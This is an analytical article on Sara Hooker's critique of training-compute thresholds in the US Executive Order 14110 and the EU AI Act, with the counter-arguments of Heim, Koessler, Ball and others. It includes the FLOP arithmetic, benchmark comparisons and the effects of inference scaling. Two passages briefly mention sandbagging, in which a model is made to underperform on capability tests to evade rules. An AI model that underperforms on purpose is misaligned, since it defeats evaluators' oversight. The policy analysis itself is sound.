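# Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds in AI regulation

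## How compute thresholds entered AI law, 2023 to mid-2024

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The essay examined compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs that sort AI models by how much computation went into training them. Hooker concluded that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Two jurisdictions had adopted compute thresholds by then. A US executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25.

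The dispute matters because no regulator can examine every model. Thorough testing takes a lot of skilled work, so regulators need an easy-to-apply rule for choosing which models to test, preferably before release. These laws use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk. If the proxy is bad, regulators will spend limited staff time on harmless models and leave dangerous ones unexamined.

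### What the thresholds count

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on these numbers, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

That total is easy to confuse with a speed. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends writing "FLOP" for the total and "FLOP/s" for the number of operations a chip can perform each second. The US order set reporting thresholds of both kinds, a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at that threshold, running at its maximum speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and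 a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same job would take about 29 days.

This suggests one way to estimate training compute: multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of the maximum they achieved. The other way starts from the model. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, describes both approaches and notes that complex architectures make the estimates harder. For an ordinary language model the rule of thumb is

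training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word-sized or smaller pieces of text it learns from. The six comes from counting. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which makes four more. In a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

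For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Doubling the text to 20 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, with no change to the model's design. Reaching the US threshold would take something like a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

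### From compute to risk

The case for regulating by this number begins with scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's training compute, size and data to its prediction error, meaning how badly it guesses the next token of unfamiliar text. A common form is

error = E + k × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the error above the floor. Improvement is steady but expensive, which is why developers plan in multiples of ten and why the legal lines are powers of ten too.

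Compute thresholds depend on three inferences: more compute means lower prediction error, lower error means greater capability, and greater capability means greater risk. The first has the best support, but only when architecture, training method and data quality are roughly constant. The second is looser, because average error over all text is a poor guide to when a model will first manage a particular task, such as finding a security flaw in a program. The third depends on facts outside the model, including who can use it and how well society can defend itself. Heim, who defends thresholds, calls the link from compute to capability and risk "perhaps the most controversial" part of the case. In a first-pass comparison of possible metrics, he rates training compute's correlation with risk as medium to high. He rates measured capabilities "high" and actual impacts "very high", but he rates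 both low on ease of measurement, and nobody can know either before training.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

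The definition rested on capability, which a developer cannot observe in a model that does not yet exist, so the order used compute to set interim reporting thresholds. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used mainly biological sequence data.

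The thresholds triggered disclosure requirements. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The reporting section did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model. A related provision required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. The interim test for such models again included the 10^26 threshold.

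According to Heim, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold of 10^26 operations as of April 2024, though one appeared to have passed the threshold for biological models. The general threshold was aimed at future models. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct.

### The EU AI Act

According to European Sources Online, the EU's legislators reached an informal deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024, the same month as Hooker's essay. The Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a model that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act uses a compute threshold to help identify those models.

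Under Article 51, a model enters that class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a legal presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a laboratory releases a more advanced model, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone amends it.

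Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". The reasons it lists for an update include algorithmic improvements and better hardware efficiency. Heim objects to the inclusion of hardware efficiency, and he seems to be right. Better hardware makes a given number of operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed the threshold, but unlike better algorithms, it does not change what a model can do with those operations.

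Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The two weeks can start before training ends, because developers allocate the computing resources for a large run in advance. Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, because of its specific characteristics, despite meeting the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

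The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25. Annex XIII, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has seven criteria for that decision, and training compute is only one of them. The others are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as an example
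- results on benchmarks and capability evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The law therefore allows a model to enter the class without reaching the 10^25 threshold, and allows a model that reaches it to be kept out. In practice the threshold probably matters more than this suggests, because a provider can calculate a compute total alone and in advance, whereas designation requires officials to notice a model, assess it and defend the decision.

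Crossing the threshold has heavier consequences than under the US order. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission Q&A, confirms that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The same document estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

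Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on which computation is counted. Recital 111 includes all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as the main training run (pre-training), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Heim would count only pre-training, because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and he considers it unworkable to require measurement and reporting each time. He also thought the choice would make little difference, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then took around 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, and 10 percent in the largest case he knew of. But an extra 10 percent can matter when a model is close to the threshold. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and a tenth as much again afterwards totals about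 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold by the recital's method and under it by Heim's. The US order had no rule on what to count.

### The argument in spring 2024

Heim's note of 5 April 2024 is the clearest short defence of thresholds from before Hooker's essay. He proposes using compute as an easy initial filter to decide which models get a closer look. Capability evaluations would then determine what safeguards a model needs. He argues that compute has advantages over other measures as a filter. Developers know it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it without seeing a model's inner workings. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford to reach it. Developers cannot easily evade it, because using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a company could train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the underlying ability.

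He doubts the 10^23 threshold for models trained on biological data, partly because a developer could escape it by adding enough other data that the training set was no longer "primarily" biological. He also concedes that post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. He therefore proposes setting thresholds with a safety buffer. That buffer would be large, since the European and American thresholds differ only by a factor of ten.

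Dean Ball, a policy writer, took the opposite view at about the same time in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. His main argument was that developers already have an incentive to reduce compute. Some US banking rules depend on a bank's size, and banks generally want to grow, whereas every AI developer wants to spend less on compute for the same result, even without regulation. He cited a model from Cohere, Hooker's employer, which he said outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. If governments raise a threshold along with the frontier, he argued, it covers only the largest firms, which already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, cheaper computing brings much of the industry under supervision. He preferred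 adapting existing law and developing voluntary testing standards.

Heim and Ball agree that developers are under great pressure to use less compute. Heim sees this as a reason to trust the measure, since a company that has already cut all it can cannot cut more to evade a rule, while Ball thinks the same pressure will make the measure less useful over time. Both can be right, because Heim is describing a single training run with the methods of its day and Ball is describing several years of improving methods. They disagree about whether a government can adjust the threshold sensibly as those methods change. Heim thinks it can, and that the threshold might need to fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how well society learns to cope with models of a given strength. Ball expected no threshold to work for long as a trigger for regulating models, though he would have kept reporting requirements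 for the very largest training runs, much like those in the American order.

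## Hooker's essay of July 2024

Hooker argues that training compute is a poor measure of a model's risk and that a fixed legal threshold does little to reduce that risk. She grants that larger models tend to write more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can then leak, but these effects also appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. No deployed model had reached the American threshold when she wrote, and only a handful would fall under the European one. She therefore sees both as precautionary rules that rest on a belief that larger models will bring dangers nobody has yet seen, and that leave the models people already use unexamined.

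In the same month, Hooker's employer, Cohere, published a companion paper for policymakers. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) covers much of the same ground in milder terms and concedes that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit". Cohere develops language models, including two of the examples in Hooker's essay, Command R and Aya 23, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, but that interest doesn't clearly favour her conclusion. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model the size of Command R (35 billion parameters) would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, so the fixed thresholds were no great burden on models like these. The ranking by performance that she proposes instead might well cover them. Hooker also sought out critics, and she thanks Heim, among many others, for comments on drafts.

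### Small models catch up

Hooker uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranks openly available models by their average score on a set of standard tests. The best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in about two years. Over the same period, a growing number of larger models scored worse than the best small one. Her leading example is Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which she says Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B "easily" outperformed.

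Some of the rise is probably an artefact. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face overhauled the leaderboard because scores were nearing the ceiling and test questions had leaked into training data. Under the new, harder tests, some models moved by as many as 59 places, and the top two, from Alibaba and Meta, both had at least 70 billion parameters. The choice of comparison also matters. It is no great surprise that many large models are bad, and a regulator would only waste some effort on them. Missing one of the best models because it falls below the compute threshold would be a more serious mistake.

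A more basic difficulty is that the leaderboard figures sort models by parameters, and the laws count compute. The two can come apart, because a developer can train a small model for much longer. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon 180B, and the model card from Meta gives just over 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. So:

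- Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The Falcon team's own figure, 43,500 days of computing at 10^15 operations per second, also comes to 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Falcon is therefore 22 times the size of the smaller model but used only about five times as much compute.

| | Falcon 180B | Llama 3 8B |
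|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 70.6 | 66.6 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 87.1 | 76.1 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 35.4 | 62.2, after instruction tuning |

"Easily outperformed" is true only of programming. Even that comparison is uneven, because Llama's score comes from a version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions, while Falcon's comes from the raw model. The two laboratories also measured their scores separately, and Almazrouei and colleagues warn that the layout of the questions alone can shift some scores by 10 to 20 points. Code made up 3 percent of Falcon's training text and about 17 percent of Llama's, and Llama saw roughly 24 times as much code in total. This is good evidence for Hooker's claim that data matters, but weaker evidence that size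 has stopped mattering.

The small model took a lot of compute to train for its size. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) puts the most efficient amount of training for 8 billion parameters at about 200 billion tokens, and Meta used 75 times that. A larger model could have matched the result with less training compute, but Meta was willing to spend more on training to get a small model, which costs less to run.

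Still, a fivefold reduction in compute in seven months is large for a model that is roughly as good overall. A threshold anywhere between the two totals would have covered Falcon but not Llama, although both are below the EU threshold, so the actual law treats them alike. Within a single family of models, ranking by compute closely matches ranking by performance. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which appeared two weeks after Hooker's essay, compares versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, built with much the same methods and about the same amount of text. Scores rise with size on 15 of 16 tests; on MMLU they go from 69.4 to 83.6 to 87.3. The largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to cross the EU threshold. But a law has to compare models from different developers and different years, and compute is a much worse guide to performance in those comparisons.

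### Gains outside the main training run

Hooker attributes much of the small models' progress to techniques that add little or nothing to training compute. Developers remove duplicate and low-quality text, and train a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" (distillation). They also let a model look up documents while it answers (retrieval), give it tools such as a search engine, or have it produce many answers and keep the best one. Producing many answers uses inference compute, the computation spent when a model runs, which neither threshold includes.

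To put a size on this she cites the same range as Heim, 5 to 20 times, but describes it as a gain in performance. Its source measured it in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated a "compute-equivalent gain":

gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute that went into the improved model and C′ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 on some test doesn't mean that the model is five times better at it, and given how slowly error falls with compute, the difference is large.

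Toolformer shows how they calculated their figures. Its developers taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, with about 0.1 percent of the original training compute. The model then beat GPT-3, which had used some 20 times as much training compute, on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, so on those questions the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Learning from a teacher model gave a gain of about 10-fold and took 2.5 percent of the original training compute. Having a second model choose among 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26-fold on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

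Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model with little besides arithmetic, and one method of training models to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold at that task but none on many other language tests. So a regulator can't simply divide a threshold by 20. But on a task where the gain is tenfold, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like an unimproved model trained with 10^25.

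Compute thresholds may still be useful, because models with more compute may well stay ahead if every developer adopts the same techniques, and several of the techniques only start to work in large models. But a fixed threshold would no longer mark the same level of capability. Distillation also hides compute more than it saves it. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve its 8-billion-parameter one, whose compute total leaves out the training of the larger model. The harder problem is that these improvements take so little compute that people other than the developer can add them after release, when any examination that the threshold triggered is already over. No way of counting training operations fixes this problem, which is probably the essay's best argument against the thresholds.

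Hooker adds that two models with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. She is right, though the American order disregarded developers' safeguards deliberately. Cohere extends the point to the setting in which people use a model, comparing compute to wattage, since the same wattage that is safe in a refrigerator is dangerous in a dangling live wire.

### What counts as an operation

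Hooker found the laws so vague about how to count compute that developers could game them. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, contain many specialised parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. She asks whether the total should include every expert or only the active ones, and recommends including all. For a model that has 100 billion parameters, uses 20 billion of them on each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens, counting the active parameters gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and counting every parameter gives 6 × 10^24. The usual rule gives the lower figure, which already includes the training of every expert, because each one learns from the tokens that reach it. Counting active parameters is therefore sensible, but a fivefold difference is too large to leave the choice to developers.

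Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar issue. Developers save memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits, sometimes as whole numbers (integers). The American order counted integer and floating-point operations alike. Hooker thinks this makes no sense because a low-precision operation contributes less to performance. The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a model trained in integers might have no countable compute. This loophole is limited, because operations on eight-bit floating-point numbers still count, and compressing a finished model to make it cheaper to run doesn't change its training total.

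Many products combine several models, with one passing its output to the next, or with agents that call on each other and on outside tools. Hooker points out that such a system can be capable even if none of its components is large, and that neither law specified whether to add up the components' compute. She raises the same question about models that one company does the main training for and releases, and that others then train further.

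Hooker's best evidence of a badly placed threshold is the American one for biological models, 10^23 operations. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute, and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, but Hooker saw no sign that they were decidedly more dangerous than earlier models. Meanwhile Galactica, a general science model with 120 billion parameters, can work with biological sequences but probably falls outside the category because of the gap that Heim had pointed out. The rule seems to cover harmless models and miss relevant ones. However, her judgement that the covered models are harmless rests on appearances, and developers whose models were wrongly covered only had to report to the government. A single threshold for all kinds of models, by contrast, is harder on multilingual models, which need more compute for each language they add,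 than on code or biology models, which need less.

Better drafting would solve most of these problems. Cohere calls the mixture-of-experts question "not an insurmountable issue", and Hooker wants standard counting rules. The combined systems are an exception, because even a perfect count for each model leaves out what several models can do together.

### Predicting abilities from scale

Hooker argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, which a regulator would want to know to justify 10^25 over some other number. She argues that prediction error is a weak guide to particular abilities, because performance on individual tasks often follows irregular curves and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Researchers often fit the formulas to fewer than 100 models, since each data point is an expensive training run, and others have had trouble reproducing some results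 even for prediction error. Forecasts are most reliable for a developer's next run and least reliable several powers of ten ahead, the range that matters for a law that has to last for years.

She reports one exception, code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Meta likewise used scaling laws to predict its largest models' scores on HumanEval before training them. Writing code is a good part of breaking into computers, though not all of it, and the American order named automated cyberattack as one of the dangers. For that risk, compute may be a better guide than her general argument suggests, but a regulator who can predict a model's score still has to determine which score is dangerous.

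Hooker treats unpredictability as a reason to distrust any threshold, but someone worried about surprises could also take it as a reason to examine closely any model larger than all earlier ones. The European Commission gives a reason of this kind for its own threshold, in a statement quoted by Cohere, saying that the abilities of models above the line "are not yet well enough understood". This rationale weakens Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified the numbers. It also commits the Commission to moving the threshold, because models above 10^25 will be unfamiliar only until developers have built many of them.

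### Fixed lines and moving ones

Hooker doesn't object to fixed thresholds in general. Doctors use them to diagnose diabetes and to decide which newborns need extra care, and governments use them for speed limits and drink-driving. She attributes their success to the shape of the data. Birth weights follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and will look much the same in ten years, but model size, training compute and training time change fast and are heavily skewed, with a few enormous values.

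The legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol works because a given level of alcohol impairs a driver about as much this year as it did last year. The bell shape matters little, since most drivers have no alcohol in their blood and the distribution is therefore highly skewed. Cohere gives the better explanation in its companion paper, attributing the success of thresholds to a clear, well-evidenced link between the measure and the harm. Hooker's argument still holds on that explanation and becomes simpler. A fixed compute threshold is fragile because what a given amount of compute can do keeps changing. A separate problem, which Kumar and Manning point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), is that any static threshold captures more models each year as training runs get larger.

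Hooker cites two precedents for "dynamic" thresholds, but they would move a compute threshold in opposite directions, so a legislator would have to choose between them. The US government raises the dollar limit for certain consumer credit rules with inflation, because a dollar buys less each year. A training operation yields more capability each year, so the same logic would lower a compute threshold. The EU's poverty line, at 60 percent of median income, depends instead on what other people earn at the time. A compute threshold set relative to other current models would rise as models grew.

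Hooker prefers a relative threshold that does not rely on compute alone. She suggests concentrating audits on the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. If a government fears biological weapons, the index should include tests of biological knowledge alongside some measure of general quality, and its contents should change as concerns change. Regulators could rank general-purpose and specialised models separately. Compute could stay in the index once governments had agreed on a standard way to count it. Governments would have to be open about which risks they are targeting, since otherwise nobody could choose the tests or judge whether they work. Cohere would also consider where people use a model and how many people it affects. These resemble the criteria that the EU Act already gives the Commission for designating models below the threshold.

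An index would track risk better than compute does. But with a compute threshold, developers know before training whether the rule will cover them, an advantage that Heim stressed and that an index would lose. Someone would also have to score every model to find the top 5 percent.

Another weakness of the percentile is that it fixes the share of models selected, so the number selected depends on how many are released. Hooker expects that number to be predictable each year, which would help new government safety institutes build up experience. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5 percent is 10 models. If they also release 200 trivial ones, such as lightly altered copies of existing models, the top 5 percent is 20. Ten more developers may then face an audit although their models haven't changed. The rule can also select too few models. If 30 of the original 200 were dangerous,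 it would still select only 10. A regulator could audit a fixed number of models instead, which would make the number predictable but could still leave dangerous models out. Or it could exclude trivial models from the count, but it would then need an easy way to test which models are big enough to be ranked, and the obvious candidate is a minimum amount of training compute.

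## Replies from GovAI and others, and the rise of inference compute, August 2024 onwards

In August 2024, a month after Hooker's essay, Heim and his GovAI colleague Leonie Koessler issued a version of *Training Compute Thresholds* in which they reply to her by name. They grant that she raises relevant challenges, but think the essay "lacks nuance" about what training compute can measure, what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They also cite her in calling training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they deny that a crude proxy makes a bad threshold.

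### A cheap test before an expensive one

Their argument rests on matching the weight of a duty to the quality of the evidence behind it. A crude measure should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, while a better measure can support costly and final ones. In practice this gives a sequence:

1. A model crosses the compute threshold. Its developer notifies the regulator, tests the model for dangerous capabilities and takes a few precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the weights from theft.
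2. The developer compares the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which particular safeguards become necessary.
3. The developer adopts the safeguards that the results call for. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the precautions.

Most AI rules would not involve compute. Bias in hiring software depends on how an employer uses the model, so the rules should apply to that use. Copyright and privacy rules should cover general-purpose models of every size. This partly addresses a concern in Cohere's companion paper that thresholds would draw safety staff away from present harms.

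Other regulators already work in two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks, although user numbers are a weak indicator of harm. In June 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had likewise argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute thresholds should not set the conditions "under which a risky activity may go ahead".

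Later tests will clear a harmless model that the threshold picked out, but nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below it, which is the more serious error. The initial-filter argument is therefore a good reply to the complaint that some large models are harmless, but a poor one to Hooker's evidence about capable small models. The remaining protection is to set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler put the frontier of mid-2024 at 10^25 to 10^26 operations and describe a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as "very cautious", because it would leave a wide margin of safety, though it would also burden many developers whose models later proved harmless.

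### Compute and its rivals

Heim and Koessler claim six useful features for training compute. It tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is known before training, can be checked by outsiders and tracks the developer's costs, so that the rules fall mainly on rich companies. They score other metrics on the same features:

| | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute | Risk estimates |
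|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | High |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Hard to circumvent | High | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Tracks cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |

These ratings are judgements. In his April note, Heim rated training compute medium to high for tracking risk, and rated capabilities high. Both ratings are now one step lower, so the gap between them is the same. The "yes" for risk estimates before training looks generous, because such estimates would depend on capability forecasts, which Heim and Koessler consider highly unreliable.

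Capability evaluations come closer to what a regulator cares about, but a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A developer could also choose convenient tests or make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Risk estimates are more direct attempts to gauge the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. They depend heavily on expert opinion because there is little historical data and a huge number of possible scenarios.

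Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to match a result that would have taken 4 × 10^25 with older methods, the effective compute is 4 × 10^25. Choosing the result to match is difficult. If it is prediction error, the adjusted figure tracks risk no better than raw compute does. If it is a benchmark score, the figure has all the benchmark's weaknesses. Publishing the figure could also reveal a company's algorithmic progress to competitors. Heim and Koessler find the metric promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

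Their comparison omits Hooker's index of several measures, though they accept part of the idea. They would combine compute with capability evaluations to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users to identify the most widely used. They wouldn't use either addition as the initial filter, because neither is available before training. How much this timing matters depends on the danger. A thief can steal a model's weights before release, so protection has to start early, but a test shortly before release may be soon enough to address misuse by the public.

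### Which way a threshold should move

Both sides expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, but it is unclear whether it should then be raised or lowered. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower a threshold meant to mark a level of capability. But they also allow start-ups and university groups to reach that capability. Lowering the threshold would put these groups under rules designed for a few rich companies and give the regulator many more developers to supervise, which is an argument for raising it.

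The two policies diverge quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so the largest run would go from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations over the same period. A threshold that followed the capability would then be 144 times lower than one that followed the largest run. A legislator who wants to catch a known danger wherever it appears needs the lower threshold, while one who wants to spot unknown dangers early needs the higher one.

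Cheaper chips add to the pressure to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. Cheaper chips don't make models safer, so a regulator who raises the threshold to spare smaller developers accepts more risk.

They also describe a dynamic threshold, set at the compute of the largest existing model or at a tenth of it. This resembles Hooker's relative threshold, but uses compute instead of her index. Regulators could still override the rule as they learned which models are risky.

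### How much of Hooker's case survives

Heim and Koessler are mostly right about the law. The American order only required reports, and the AI Act allows both rebuttal under Article 52(2) and designation of smaller models, so neither treats compute as the final measure of danger. But Heim and Koessler read the rebuttal route generously, as letting a provider with reassuring test results stop further evaluations and relax its security. The Act's standard for rebuttal is stricter than that. Rebuttal also helps only with harmless models above the threshold, so it doesn't address dangerous ones below it.

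Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so Hooker's complaint that the laws ignore such work is partly wrong about the EU. The recital also goes against Heim and Koessler, who repeat Heim's advice not to count this work. They add that scaling laws describe only pre-training. Leaving aside a small robotics model, they also raise the highest figure they know of for fine-tuning from 10 to 14 percent of pre-training compute. The recital doesn't fully answer Hooker's objection, because it counts the compute an enhancement uses rather than how much it improves the model, and tool use of the Toolformer kind improves a model a lot with almost no compute.

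Heim and Koessler also concede that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, though they think the details matter little when training runs grow fourfold a year. That is fair for small discrepancies, but the fivefold discrepancy possible with a mixture-of-experts model is larger than a year of growth. They are unsure whether a threshold for biological models makes sense, since specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on the quality of their data.

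Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, who also defend thresholds, take much the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. They recommend a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", but describe a case that no such filter would catch. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it needed less than six hours to list tens of thousands of them, and some were biochemical agents that chemists already knew. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that, even without a statutory threshold, courts could use training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

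Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* appeared in October 2024, the month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that relied on a compute threshold. The article proposes a threshold just above the compute of GPT-4, which regulators would raise if tests on the next generation found nothing dangerous. It mainly argues that replacing thresholds with direct measurement of dangerous capabilities would require testing every new model, at a cost start-ups couldn't afford. This argument works against anyone who wants no filter at all, but Hooker wanted a different filter, and ranking models by ordinary benchmarks costs far less than testing whether each one can help design a weapon.

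### Reasoning models

Heim and Koessler accepted counting only pre-training compute because they expected later improvements to be gradual, and unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others or "skip multiple generations" of growth in compute. A test of this prediction came within weeks, when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. This was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI developed this ability with reinforcement learning, a form of training that has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute for each question.

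The compute that developers used after pre-training soon exceeded earlier figures. In the GovAI report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) cites an account that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. A regulator who counted only pre-training would then miss about half the total. The EU's cumulative count therefore looks more sensible than it did in 2024, compared with the advice to leave out later training.

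The prediction about skipping generations is harder to assess. Ord estimates that Grok 4's later training used roughly 10^26 operations and sees no great improvement from it, perhaps because reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. Heim and Koessler had also expected much larger models to stay ahead. They may be right, even though reasoning now lets models trained with just under 10^25 operations do what only models well above that level could do before.

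### Trading training for inference

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far extra inference compute can replace training compute. Their baseline is the compute an efficiently trained model uses per token of output. It grows with roughly the square root of training compute, because compute per token grows with the number of parameters, and developers who train efficiently increase parameters and data together. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they put the baseline at about 10^11 operations. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute, after which performance usually stops improving. In mathematics and programming, however, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training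 compute.

The evidence comes from studies between 2022 and 2024, many of which had a model produce numerous answers and then picked the best. On one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. None of these experiments was designed to measure the savings in training compute for legal purposes, and most predate reasoning models, so the estimates are rough and may understate what newer methods can do.

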